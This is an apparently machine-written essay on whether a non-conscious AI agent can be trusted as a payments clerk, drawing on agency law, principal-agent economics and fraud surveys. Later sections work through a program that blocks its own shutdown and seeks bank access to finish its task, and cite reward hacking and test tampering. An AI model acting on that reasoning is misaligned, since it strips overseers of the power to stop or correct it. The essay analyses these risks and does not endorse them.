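# Can a machine that is not conscious be trusted as a worker?

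## The two arguments and the terms they use

Whether a machine that has no experiences could be a trustworthy worker is a question in the philosophy of trust and the ethics of artificial intelligence. Suppose a company needs a payments clerk. The clerk compares each supplier invoice with the order and the delivery record, then either approves it, which releases the money, or sends it back. The company can appoint a person or a program that is not conscious. Both are equally good at reading invoices, so skill does not decide the choice.

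A skilled clerk can still do the company a lot of harm. The clerk can cheat by approving a supplier's inflated bill in return for a favour, shirk by approving bills without reading them, or steal by inventing a supplier and collecting its payments. All of these take a motive, and a program that feels nothing seems to have none. Some people conclude from this that the company should prefer the program, while others conclude that the company cannot trust it at all.

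The program in the case is an AI agent, meaning that it pursues an assigned task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. It might open the mailbox, look up an order in a database, write to the supplier about a discrepancy and release a payment, without anyone setting the sequence beforehand. The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a worker acts. In law, an agent acts for a principal, under the principal's control, and can make commitments to outsiders, such as suppliers, that bind the principal. Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, and calling a program an agent does not give it legal standing.

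Firms already give such programs work of this kind. In *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do*, Illingworth (2026) lists browsing the web, sending email, writing code and booking flights among their tasks. Some of the programs wait for human approval before acting, and others run unsupervised for hours or months. One product he describes, from the AI company Perplexity, coordinates 19 AI models, described as "specialised employees", for $200 a month. *The Missing Layer of Governance in Agentic AI* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds identity, hiring, clinical triage (deciding which patients need attention first) and payments to the list of things people and organisations now delegate.

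### What the case assumes about consciousness

"Not conscious" here means lacking phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Schwitzgebel (2026), in the draft book *AI and Consciousness*, gives as examples the sting of a pinched hand, a tune hummed silently and the feeling of thirst. He contrasts these with mental processes that nobody experiences, such as the early visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on the retina. A program doing the clerk's work could likewise take in an invoice, compare it with an order and find the error without experiencing anything, so calling it non-conscious does not imply that it is unintelligent.

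The program's lack of consciousness is an assumption made for the sake of argument, not a finding about real systems. Experts disagree about whether real systems are conscious or could become so. Schwitzgebel cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who asserted in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 estimated about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade. He also cites skeptics, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who think conscious AI is far off if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey he reports of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that nobody knows, and that people will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anybody does.

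### The argument for the program

With the stipulation in place, the reasoning in the program's favour runs as follows.

1. The program is not conscious.
2. What is not conscious has no desires, so the program has no desires.
3. What has no desires has no self-interest, so the program has no self-interest.
4. A worker without self-interest has no reason to cheat, shirk or steal.
5. So the company can trust the program more than it can trust a person.

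The first argument comes from the case. A well-known defender of the second is John Searle, a philosopher who spent much of his career denying that computers understand anything. In 2014, Searle responded to the fear that superintelligent machines might set out to destroy humanity by arguing that such a danger would require real malice. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes the key step: "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." In a longer passage, reproduced in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Searle denies that the machinery has beliefs, desires or motivations. If his inference rules out a machine that wants to end the human race, it also rules out one that wants to pocket a supplier's payment. Hibbard rejects Searle's reassurance because the danger lies in a machine's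 behaviour, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. They disagree about whether something that feels nothing can still have goals.

Self-interest, in the third line, means a worker's pursuit of its own benefit, as distinct from the principal's. The human clerk may want money, an easier afternoon, or help for a cousin with a failing business. The reasoning behind the third line is that if the program wants nothing, nothing could count as its own benefit. *No Self-interest Value for Machines* also proposes machines without self-interest, but on different grounds. It calls human emotions selfish and recommends regulating the values of machines as societies regulate cars, food and household chemicals. Under that proposal, people have to secure the absence of self-interest by rules and presumably by inspection, whereas in the numbered argument it follows from the absence of consciousness. A company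 buying a machine clerk would therefore need to ask the vendor for evidence that it lacks self-interest under the proposal, but not under the numbered argument.

The fifth line compares the program with a person, and the comparison depends on two unstated claims. One is that a human clerk has reasons to cheat, shirk or steal, or at least that the company cannot rule them out. The other is that bad payments come mostly from bad motives. If a program could release the same wrong payment for reasons unrelated to its own benefit, the fifth line might be false even if the first four were true.

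Albania's government has made this argument in public. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a program called Diella to his cabinet. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported that the government expected it to help tackle corruption in public spending. Diella's address to parliament included the claim that it had "no personal ambition or interests". Rama promised that public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, would be "100% incorruptible", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. An official who awards these contracts faces the same temptations as the payments clerk, on a larger scale.

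Opposition lawmakers answered that the program was a way for the government to hide graft, though by Semini's account they did not explain how. Jakes reports in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, for the New York Times, that the leaders of the agency that created Diella are themselves accused of rigging tenders. The five lines above are about the program, not these people. It is also unclear how much Diella decides. DW described it as a chatbot working within defined parameters, and an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told the broadcaster that he knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Albania therefore provides a vivid example of the argument but very little evidence about whether its conclusion is true.

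A milder version concerns information, where the temptation is to mislead. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* describes someone surrounded by people who keep trying to deceive them. Such a person might stop looking for a well-meaning adviser and settle for one with no intentions at all, since it could not intend to deceive them. The essay adds the condition that a chatbot can be only as neutral as the material it draws on. In the clerk's case, this condition would mean considering who supplied the program's data and instructions.

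### The counterargument

People who favour the human clerk, or who at least refuse to call the program trustworthy, reason in this way.

1. To trust a worker, a principal needs one of two things: motives that the worker shares with the principal, or a worker whom somebody can hold to account.
2. The program shares no motives with the company, because it has no motives.
3. Nobody can hold the program to account, because nothing that happens to it matters to it.
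4. So the company cannot trust the program, and can at most rely on it.

According to the first line, a worker can be trusted if it wants what the company wants or if someone can hold it to account. To conclude that the program cannot be trusted, the argument must therefore show both that the program does not care about the company and that no penalty affects it.

The conclusion depends on a distinction between reliance and trust. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, whatever makes it perform. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, describes it as planning on a thing's happening and working around the supposition that it will. A person can rely even on a bus that is often late. Trust is reliance plus a further element, such as expected goodwill or commitment, whose failure counts as betrayal. Philosophers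 dispute what the further element is, but many identify it by asking how people react when things go wrong. An alarm clock that fails disappoints its owner but does not betray her. If the human clerk has been paying a cousin's invented firm for two years, the company's owner has a grievance against the clerk that she could not have against a clock. The two sides disagree about whether she could have that grievance against the program.

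*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the counterargument. Ryan was objecting to a European Commission expert group that had urged people to trust AI, including the technology itself. He argues that AI has no feelings with which to respond to someone's dependence on it, and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. It therefore does not qualify for trust, whether trust is based on goodwill or on obligation. He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets the people who build and deploy it evade responsibility. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and wrote it years before companies could rent out general-purpose agents by the month. But his reasons concern feeling and responsibility, not the number of tasks a system can do.

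Others have defended single lines of the counterargument. The philosopher Margaret Boden supports the second, arguing in *The Future of Intelligence* (2018) that computers cannot care because human caring rests on human needs. Alberto Giubilini, on the Practical Ethics blog at Oxford, connects trust with accountability because a person who is ready to feel betrayed, or even let down, already treats the other party as responsible for what it does. He thinks nobody takes that attitude to a tool, so tools can differ in reliability but not in trustworthiness.

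The most forceful source for the third line is Illingworth, who describes an AI agent in terms the other camp could almost have used. It has no preferences, no reputation and no fear of getting things wrong, and it bears no consequences for failure. He points out that game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, assumes players with something at stake. Repeated dealings keep people honest because each of them has a reputation to lose. A company can count on a human employee's mortgage, career and conscience. He also cites a February 2026 paper by Martin Prause, which concludes that an agent without stakes creates moral hazard, the economists' term for risk-taking by a party that does not bear the losses. In this argument the mortgage gives the human clerk a reason to stay honest and keep the job, whereas in the first it tempts the clerk to steal.

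One reservation about the word "tool" comes from the philosophy of trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, which might be "natural or artificial". She required that an agent have a will, but she understood this broadly enough to include a firm or a government body. Her wording leaves open whether a payments program could also qualify.

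### Where the two arguments meet

The two conclusions may not contradict each other, though they sound as if they do. Ryan accepts that AI meets every requirement of what he calls the rational account of trust, on which trusting something means predicting how it will perform. He denies that this is trust and calls it reliance. A defender of the program could concede the word "trust" and change the fifth line to "the company can rely on the program more than on a person", which is compatible with Ryan's conclusion.

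Two disagreements would remain after the change of wording. The first is factual and concerns whether a program without self-interest would make fewer bad payments than an equally skilled person. The second is whether the job calls for anything beyond reliance. A company that could check every invoice would have little need to trust its clerk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that past a certain point, people who monitor and constrain a worker trust that worker less. But no company checks everything. It leaves the clerk some discretion, and when money goes missing, it wants someone to explain where it went.

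Employees managed by a program seem to be swayed by both arguments. According to the HKUST Business Review, people worry less about algorithms judging them or misusing their data than about human managers doing so, and the article itself describes AI managers as free from greed and impatience. Yet people trust AI managers less than human ones. The article says trust depends on ability, integrity and benevolence, and gives AI managers the advantage in the first two, which leaves benevolence to explain the lower trust. These are attitudes towards a manager rather than a clerk, and they show how much people trust AI managers, which can differ from how much they should.

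## Self-interest and conflict of interest at work

Economists have a standard account of why workers with their own interests are expensive to employ. It supports the argument for the program better than any claim about human greed does, because it applies equally to clerks who would never steal.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, argue that when a principal leaves some decisions to an agent and both look after their own welfare, the agent will probably not always act in the principal's best interests. The paper opens with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that directors who manage other people's money do not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling added a breakdown of the resulting agency costs into three parts. When a company lets a clerk approve payments, it spends money on monitoring, for instance by paying a second person to check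 large ones. The clerk may also spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct or promising compensation for bad conduct. Some payments will still go out that the company would have refused had it looked for itself, and the value of these is the residual loss.

### Hidden effort and hidden information

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström models an employer who can see a worker's results but not the worker's effort. The results depend partly on effort and partly on chance. The worker's welfare is U(w) − V(a), the value of the wage w minus the burden of the effort a, and the burden grows with the effort. Holmström attributes the whole conflict between employer and worker to V(a). Even an honest clerk may check the fortieth invoice of the afternoon less closely than the first.

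One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the employer could see the effort, it would pay a flat wage and ask for one unit of effort. Because it sees only how long the machine ran, it has to let the wage rise with the running time. This exposes the worker to bad luck, and because he dislikes risk, he wants compensation for it. In the numerical version, the best available contract gets only half a unit of effort, and the model's measure of the two parties' combined welfare falls by a quarter.

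In a footnote to the same paper, Holmström considers a worker who doesn't mind effort at all up to some limit and can't work beyond it. Such a worker goes to the limit under a contract that only shares out risk, so the incentive problem disappears. A program that feels neither boredom nor fatigue seems to fit this description. It uses electricity and computing time, but the company pays for these openly, and the program has no reason to economise on them secretly. If the stipulation were wrong and the program found the work unpleasant, it would still be an open question whether that affected what it did.

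Workers also know things that employers don't. The 1979 paper covers a worker who learns how difficult the task is only after the terms of pay are fixed, and who can then adjust effort without the employer knowing why. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a related problem from his first job. At 23 he visited the factories of Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, to collect data for a model that would help headquarters allocate investment. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their factory the money, and he came to doubt the data. A program that gains nothing from a larger budget has no such reason to distort its figures.

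### The price of a bonus

Employers who cannot observe effort commonly tie pay to results. An example shows what this costs them. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the employer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A worker who makes no effort succeeds with probability 0.5. Effort raises the probability to 0.8, but the worker finds it as unwelcome as losing 10 in pay. The employer can see whether the job succeeded but not whether the worker tried. Pay cannot be negative. For simplicity, the worker cares only about average pay and the burden of effort, and has no better offer elsewhere.

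If the employer offers a bonus b for success, the worker can expect 0.8b − 10 with effort and 0.5b without it. The worker therefore makes the effort only if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b, so that b ≥ 10/0.3 = 33.3.

The expected pay is 0.8 × 33.3 = 26.7, and the employer keeps 80 − 26.7 = 53.3. A program, by comparison, costs 5 to run and succeeds with probability q.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Average cost to employer | Employer keeps |
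| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, no bonus | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Person, bonus of 33.3 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Person whose effort the employer can see | 0.8 | 10 | 70 |
| Program | q | 5 | 100q − 5 |

The program is the better choice if 100q − 5 is more than 53.3, which means q must exceed 0.583. The strongest argument for the machine is that it doesn't have to be as good as the person. A program that succeeds 60% of the time fails twice as often as the motivated worker, but the employer still does better by using it.

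Most of the program's advantage comes from the 16.7 difference between the second and third rows. The worker receives this amount on top of compensation for effort, without cheating, because the worker has no money to lose. If pay could be negative, the employer could collect 16.7 from the worker after a failure and pay out 16.7 after a success. The gap between the two outcomes would still be 33.3, but average pay would drop to 10 and the employer would keep 70. Holmström gives the general version, in which the employer in effect rents the job to a worker who doesn't mind risk, but few payments clerks could afford the rent.

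Sometimes a bonus is not worth paying. If success were worth 80 instead of 100, the employer would keep 40 without the bonus and 37.3 with it, so it would settle for a worker who doesn't try. The effort would have added 24 in value for a burden of 10, so both parties could have gained from it, but the bonus needed to get that effort would cost the employer more than the effort adds. A program with no burden of effort avoids that loss too.

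The case is weak because the employer may not know q, the program's success rate. The employer doesn't need to observe whether the person is trying, because the bonus makes trying worthwhile. But no bonus will raise the program's success rate, so the employer has to find out what it is. If the vendor reports 0.8 and the true rate on the employer's invoices is 0.55, the employer keeps 50 and would have done better with the person. Telling 0.55 apart from 0.583 with the usual 95% confidence takes about 850 jobs, and someone has to check whether each one succeeded. The employer also still faces a problem of hidden information, now with the vendor, who knows more about the program and wants to sell it.

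Checking a program also accomplishes less than checking a person. Holmström points out that if an employer's checks measure effort exactly, and it can impose heavy enough penalties, even a tiny chance of a check is enough to make the worker do the right thing. A company that examines one invoice in fifty can thus get a clerk who doesn't know which one it will examine to take care with the other forty-nine too. With a program, the same check catches whatever is wrong with that one invoice and helps estimate q, but it doesn't improve the other forty-nine unless somebody uses the result to change the program.

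### How much do dishonest workers cost?

The example is about effort, but people who argue for the program usually begin with theft. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud, publishes a survey of workplace fraud every two years. The latest, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median loss was $104,000 and the average $1,457,000. A typical fraud ran for twelve months before anyone detected it.

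An employer has reason to worry about a payments clerk's motives. Accounting staff committed 13% of the frauds, with a median loss of $164,000. About 30% of the accounting cases involved billing schemes, such as invoices from invented suppliers, and 27% involved tampering with cheques and other payments. Employers would have had trouble screening these people out, because across all departments 88% of the perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge and 85% had no known history of discipline for fraud. Many had visible reasons to want money, with 39% living beyond their means and 29% in financial difficulties.

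The survey does not show how often clerks steal, because its sample contains no honest employees. ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only cases in which the investigation was finished and the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. Small, unsolved and unnoticed thefts are therefore scarce or absent from the sample.

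The report's best-known number, that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' estimate. ACFE multiplies it by the value of world output to get more than $5.5 trillion. The 2014 edition gave the same 5%, which, according to the Journal of Accountancy, was the median of the experts' guesses about all types of fraud, including fraud by outsiders. Known losses are smaller. For ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (2025), employees and board members reported their companies' revenue and known losses, and the median loss was 1.07% of revenue in 2023 and 1.06% in 2024. Those figures also include fraud by outsiders, which the respondents rated as more likely than fraud by staff. The true share is probably higher than 1%, because some fraud goes undiscovered, but there is little reason to treat 5% as the amount that honest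 software would save.

ACFE defines occupational fraud as the deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment. A program that has no personal benefit to seek cannot commit it, even if it sends money to the wrong place. Replacing a clerk with such a program therefore reduces the clerk's share of the fraud figures to zero by definition. The survey doesn't show whether the company is better off, because it doesn't measure the cost of mistaken payments by clerks or by programs.

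### Mistakes and misdirected effort

A program can pay the same invoice twice because the supplier changed the format of its invoice numbers. No motive is involved, and a person could make the same mistake. But a tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch, while identical copies of a program tend to repeat the same mistake on every invoice of that kind until someone notices. The company can then correct all the copies at once, which it cannot do with its staff. Whether the program's mistakes cost more than the clerk's depends on how quickly someone notices them.

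Employers also suffer losses when workers do exactly what they are rewarded for. Steven Kerr's 1975 management article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gives the example of an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers are more likely to complain when an insurer pays them too little than when it pays too much. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, so writing to a doctor for clarification counted against them. New employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

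*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Raising the reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. The paper uses the dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics said would push out curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write. In the model, the critics can be right. If an important task is hard enough to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonuses, even for tasks the employer can measure perfectly. A company can easily measure how fast a payments clerk works, but it can't count the forgeries the clerk let through, because it doesn't know they were forgeries.

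Holmström gives a version with a single measure. The employer values only the first activity, e₁, but the measure records e₁ + e₂, so the worker can also raise it through the second activity, which Holmström calls manipulation. The stronger the bonus, the more manipulation the employer pays for. Holmström applies the model to the bank Wells Fargo, which tracked its branch managers' sales daily. Some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but cost it $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation.

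A program that wants nothing can still behave like the managers who wanted their bonuses, because of how developers train it. In much of the training, the program generates outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developer's software adjusts the program to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score plays the role that the bonus had in the model. If it rewards e₂ as well as e₁, training will produce both, whether or not the program feels any attraction to a high score.

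In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The company wanted useful answers but had partly rewarded answers that people liked. AI agents have also passed tests by tampering with them instead of doing the work.

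Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is hard to apply to a program trained by scores. An employer who distrusts the measures of a teacher's work can pay the teacher a fixed salary and rely on whatever else makes teachers teach well. A developer can use several scores or have experts do the scoring, but has no equivalent of the fixed salary, because training requires some judgment of which outputs were better. The program's conduct on the unmeasured part of the job depends on how well that judgment generalizes to it.

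### What people give beyond their pay

A fixed salary works only if people do more than their contract compels them to, and there is evidence that they do. In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982), the economist George Akerlof discussed a group of young women who recorded customers' payments at a utility company. The company required 300 entries an hour, and the women averaged 353, although faster workers earned no more than slower ones. Akerlof interpreted the extra work as part of an exchange of gifts. The company paid more than the women could have earned elsewhere and did not press the slower ones, and the group exceeded the standard in return. Professional pride can have a similar effect without any gift from the employer. For example, an accountant may dislike leaving a discrepancy unexplained even if no one would ever find it.

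This weakens the case for the program considerably. Suppose the worker in the example would make the effort for a flat payment of 10, out of decency or pride. The employer then keeps 70, as in the third row of the table, and the program has to succeed more than 75% of the time to be worth having. The standard model assumes that workers have the self-interest criticized in the first argument, so a company that uses the model will overestimate the cost of an ordinary conscientious clerk. The extra effort may also go into the parts of the job that nobody measures, where bonuses do the most damage.

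Goodwill is unreliable, though, because a clerk who feels badly treated may do less than the contract requires. ACFE found that 45% of perpetrators had experienced trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor evaluation, fear of losing the job or a refused promotion. Without the same figure for honest employees, we can't tell whether resentment contributed. A company that replaces its clerk with a program avoids the risk of resentment but also loses the possible benefit of goodwill, and it loses more if its relations with its staff are good.

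### Whose interests does the program serve?

A program's work can involve a conflict of interest even if the program has no self-interest, because a conflict exists whenever anyone who shapes the work gains by serving the company badly. A developer trained the program, a firm configured it, and advertisers or suppliers might pay to appear in its recommendations. The argument that the program is dependable because it lacks self-interest depends on the unstated assumption that if the worker has no interests, no interest conflicts with the company's.

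A program with no stake in a payment can still serve the interests of a vendor that has one. For example, a vendor might supply a payments program at a low price and earn a fee on every payment the program releases. The vendor gains a little whenever the program approves a doubtful invoice, and it can set the threshold to approve more of them. A human clerk offered a bribe by a supplier has to weigh it against the risk, and may refuse or report it. The vendor doesn't have to persuade its program, and one setting affects every customer.

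In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee had made the change without approval and that the company had reversed it. If his account is right, nobody at the top ordered the change. Either way, one line of text was enough to tilt Grok's answers about who spread misinformation in favour of its maker's owner, even though Grok had no reputation of its own to protect.

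Advertising builds a conflict of interest into a chatbot company's business. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers. Users may have trouble checking such promises. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 179 participants used a chatbot that, in some versions, included product advertisements in its replies. Participants struggled to notice the advertising and tended to prefer the replies that concealed it. The researchers built the chatbot themselves, so the result shows how such a system can affect its users, but not whether any company is using one.

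The people who deploy a program may have more to gain from it than its maker does. In ACFE's cases, ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $475,000 for owners and executives. Replacing a clerk with a program removes someone from the group with the smaller median loss. A finance director who wants to send money to a relative's firm may also write the program's instructions. The accusations against the creators of Albania's procurement program raise the same worry on a national scale. A machine without ambition can carry out a corrupt official's plan, and its reputation for impartiality may make the result harder to question.

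The law has long addressed such conflicts in human agents by imposing a duty of loyalty to the principal, which includes not taking benefits from third parties in connection with the work. A clerk who accepts a supplier's favours breaches this duty even if the invoices are correct. The program cannot owe this duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so any duty has to fall on a person or a firm.

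Several scholars have proposed extending it in that direction. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that many AI systems contain conflicts of interest that quietly benefit their creators at the user's expense. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises such conflicts, discloses those that remain and puts the user's interests first. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that privacy law should forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies agency law and the economics of the principal-agent problem to AI agents. He treats loyalty as one of the problems they raise, and he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and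 make decisions people cannot interpret.

A duty of loyalty would bar the vendor in the payments case from taking money from suppliers for favourable treatment, and might require it to disclose the fee per payment or give it up. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019, against an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, which are bound to act in their users' interests. The directors of these companies already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and where the business depends on advertising, the shareholders' interests may conflict with the users' every day. A duty to users would protect nobody if it gave way whenever this happened, but enforcing it every time would forbid the business model.

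That objection has less force against a vendor that a company pays directly for a payments program. Such a vendor can earn its living from its customer, as accountants do, so a ban on taking money from the other side would cost it only improper income. The harder problem is proving a conflict of interest. An investigator who suspects a human clerk can look for a new car or check a cousin's bank account. If a program's threshold lets through slightly too many doubtful invoices, the vendor may have set it as a favour to someone or through honest misjudgment, and the program could behave identically in both cases. Any evidence of a motive will be in the vendor's contracts and correspondence, which its customer normally has no right to see.

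## Consciousness, goals and interests

The argument for the program has another gap, which would remain even if every vendor and finance director were honest. In this argument, the program has no desires because it is not conscious, and no self-interest because it has no desires. Whether these steps hold depends on what "self-interest" means. The word covers several things that occur together in people, but a machine could have some without the others.

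Suppose a clerk pays an invented supplier and keeps the money. The clerk enjoys having the money and dreads being caught. This is a felt stake, meaning a way things can go well or badly for a being in its own experience. The clerk also has a functional goal, which is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything. Here the goal is getting the money, so if the auditor starts checking large payments, the clerk switches to small ones. Finally, the clerk tries to keep the job, perhaps without liking it, because the fraud depends on it. This is instrumental self-preservation, which means acting to stay in operation because that helps to reach some other goal.

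The assumption that the program has no experiences rules out only feelings, such as enjoying money or fearing dismissal. The program can still have the functional goal of getting every valid invoice paid by its due date. For example, if a supplier doesn't answer, it writes again, and if the order is missing from the database, it looks for a scanned copy. It might also act to avoid being switched off in the middle of the month, because it can't pay invoices while it is off.

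A program that works to get valid invoices paid on time is not yet self-interested, because the company wants the same thing. Problems start when the program's goal differs slightly from the company's, for example if it gives much more weight to paying on time than to paying correctly. They can also start when the program acts to stay in operation and someone wants to switch it off. In either case, the company can lose what it would lose to a selfish clerk, even though the program can't enjoy any gain.

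### Goals in things that feel nothing

A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from poisons, adjusting its course as conditions change. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use this example in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* to argue that basic agency, the ability to interact with an environment in a goal-directed way, does not require consciousness. Chai and Railton (2025) apply the word more widely in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, none of which refers to experience. The dimensions include representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning from results and working without outside control. A sponge larva that finds a place to settle on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both score low on these, but Chai and Railton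 see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

Searle would have called these goals only apparent. He held that people who call a lawn thirsty are talking as if it had a desire, and he thought much the same of computers. Formosa and colleagues say something similar about current AI, although they don't think agency needs consciousness. In their view, a bacterium pursues its own survival, while an AI system optimises what its designers specified in advance, so the system's goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". Part of their case is the factual claim that AI systems react mechanically to prompts and cannot adapt to new contexts. This fits chatbots better than AI agents, since an agent that looks up an order, gets an error and tries another route is adapting at least a little. The rest of their case concerns whose goals these are, not whether the system has any.

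Searle's reply does not save the argument that a non-conscious program will not cheat because it has no desires. That argument relies on two different meanings of "desire". If a desire is a state that somebody experiences, a non-conscious program has none by definition, but it might still cheat, because a merely apparent goal of paying on time can release a bad payment just as a real one would. If a desire is any functional goal, a worker without desires would have nothing to cheat for, but a program's lack of consciousness does not show that it has no such goals.

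### Why almost any goal gives a reason to keep operating

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. He explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally in *The superintelligent will* that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any goal. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

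For the payments program, the reasoning might go like this.

1. Its goal is that all the month's valid invoices get paid by the last day.
2. If it runs all month, the chance of this is 95%. If someone switches it off halfway, a temporary worker takes over and the chance falls to 60%.
3. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. If the program does nothing about that, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%.
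4. If the program blocks the shutdown, the chance is 95%.
5. A program that chooses whatever makes its goal most likely therefore blocks the shutdown.

None of these steps involves fear, pleasure or a wish to live. The program has a reason to keep operating because there are invoices to pay.

The same reasoning applies to resources. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to get more of both. The payments program would finish sooner if it could release larger sums without a second signature, or if it had the bank passwords. A thief would want the same access. An auditor who found the program acquiring that access couldn't conclude that anyone was planning a theft, but the company's money would be less safe either way.

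### What the argument assumes about the program

These steps need a program that can represent its own shutdown and act on it. Software that only sorts invoices by date has a functional goal in a thin sense, but it has no model of being switched off, so it can't reason this way. The steps also assume that shutdown would set the goal back. Suppose the company is replacing the program with a better version that would succeed 97% of the time. Leaving the switch alone then gives a 95.2% chance of success, slightly more than blocking it, and switching itself off at once would give the best chance.

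*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a result that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Under certain assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans ahead, it will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers the alternative. Self-preservation in this sense depends on the agent's preferences. An agent can even seek its own shutdown, which would be hard to explain if the behaviour came from a survival instinct.

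A more damaging objection is that agents can have more than one goal. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad points out that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The payments program could also have a second goal. If it gets 100 points for getting all the invoices paid and loses 10 for interfering with its own shutdown, leaving the switch alone is now worth 91.5 points on average and blocking it 85, so the program leaves it alone.

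Thorstad is right that no one can predict what a program will do from convergence alone. But he is arguing against the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, which he says needs a far stronger argument. An employer choosing a clerk has reason to worry about a weaker claim, that a program might bend the rules to finish the month's work, because that could cost the company a lot of money.

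The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned whether agents have a general tendency towards self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, knowing nothing about what an agent wants, "we should not give better than even odds" to its making choices that promote its survival. A randomly chosen set of desires might be satisfied just as well without the agent. *The Veto Variable* replies that, whatever agents in general are like, an early shutdown makes success less likely for any goal that takes time and needs the agent's continued operation. A payments clerk's job is like that, and the company chose the goal, so Gallow's random draw is a poor model of it. The paper concedes, however, that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The company can work out the direction of its program's incentive, but it has to look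 at the program's behaviour, the subject of the next section, to find out how strong that incentive is.

### Does a survival drive have to evolve?

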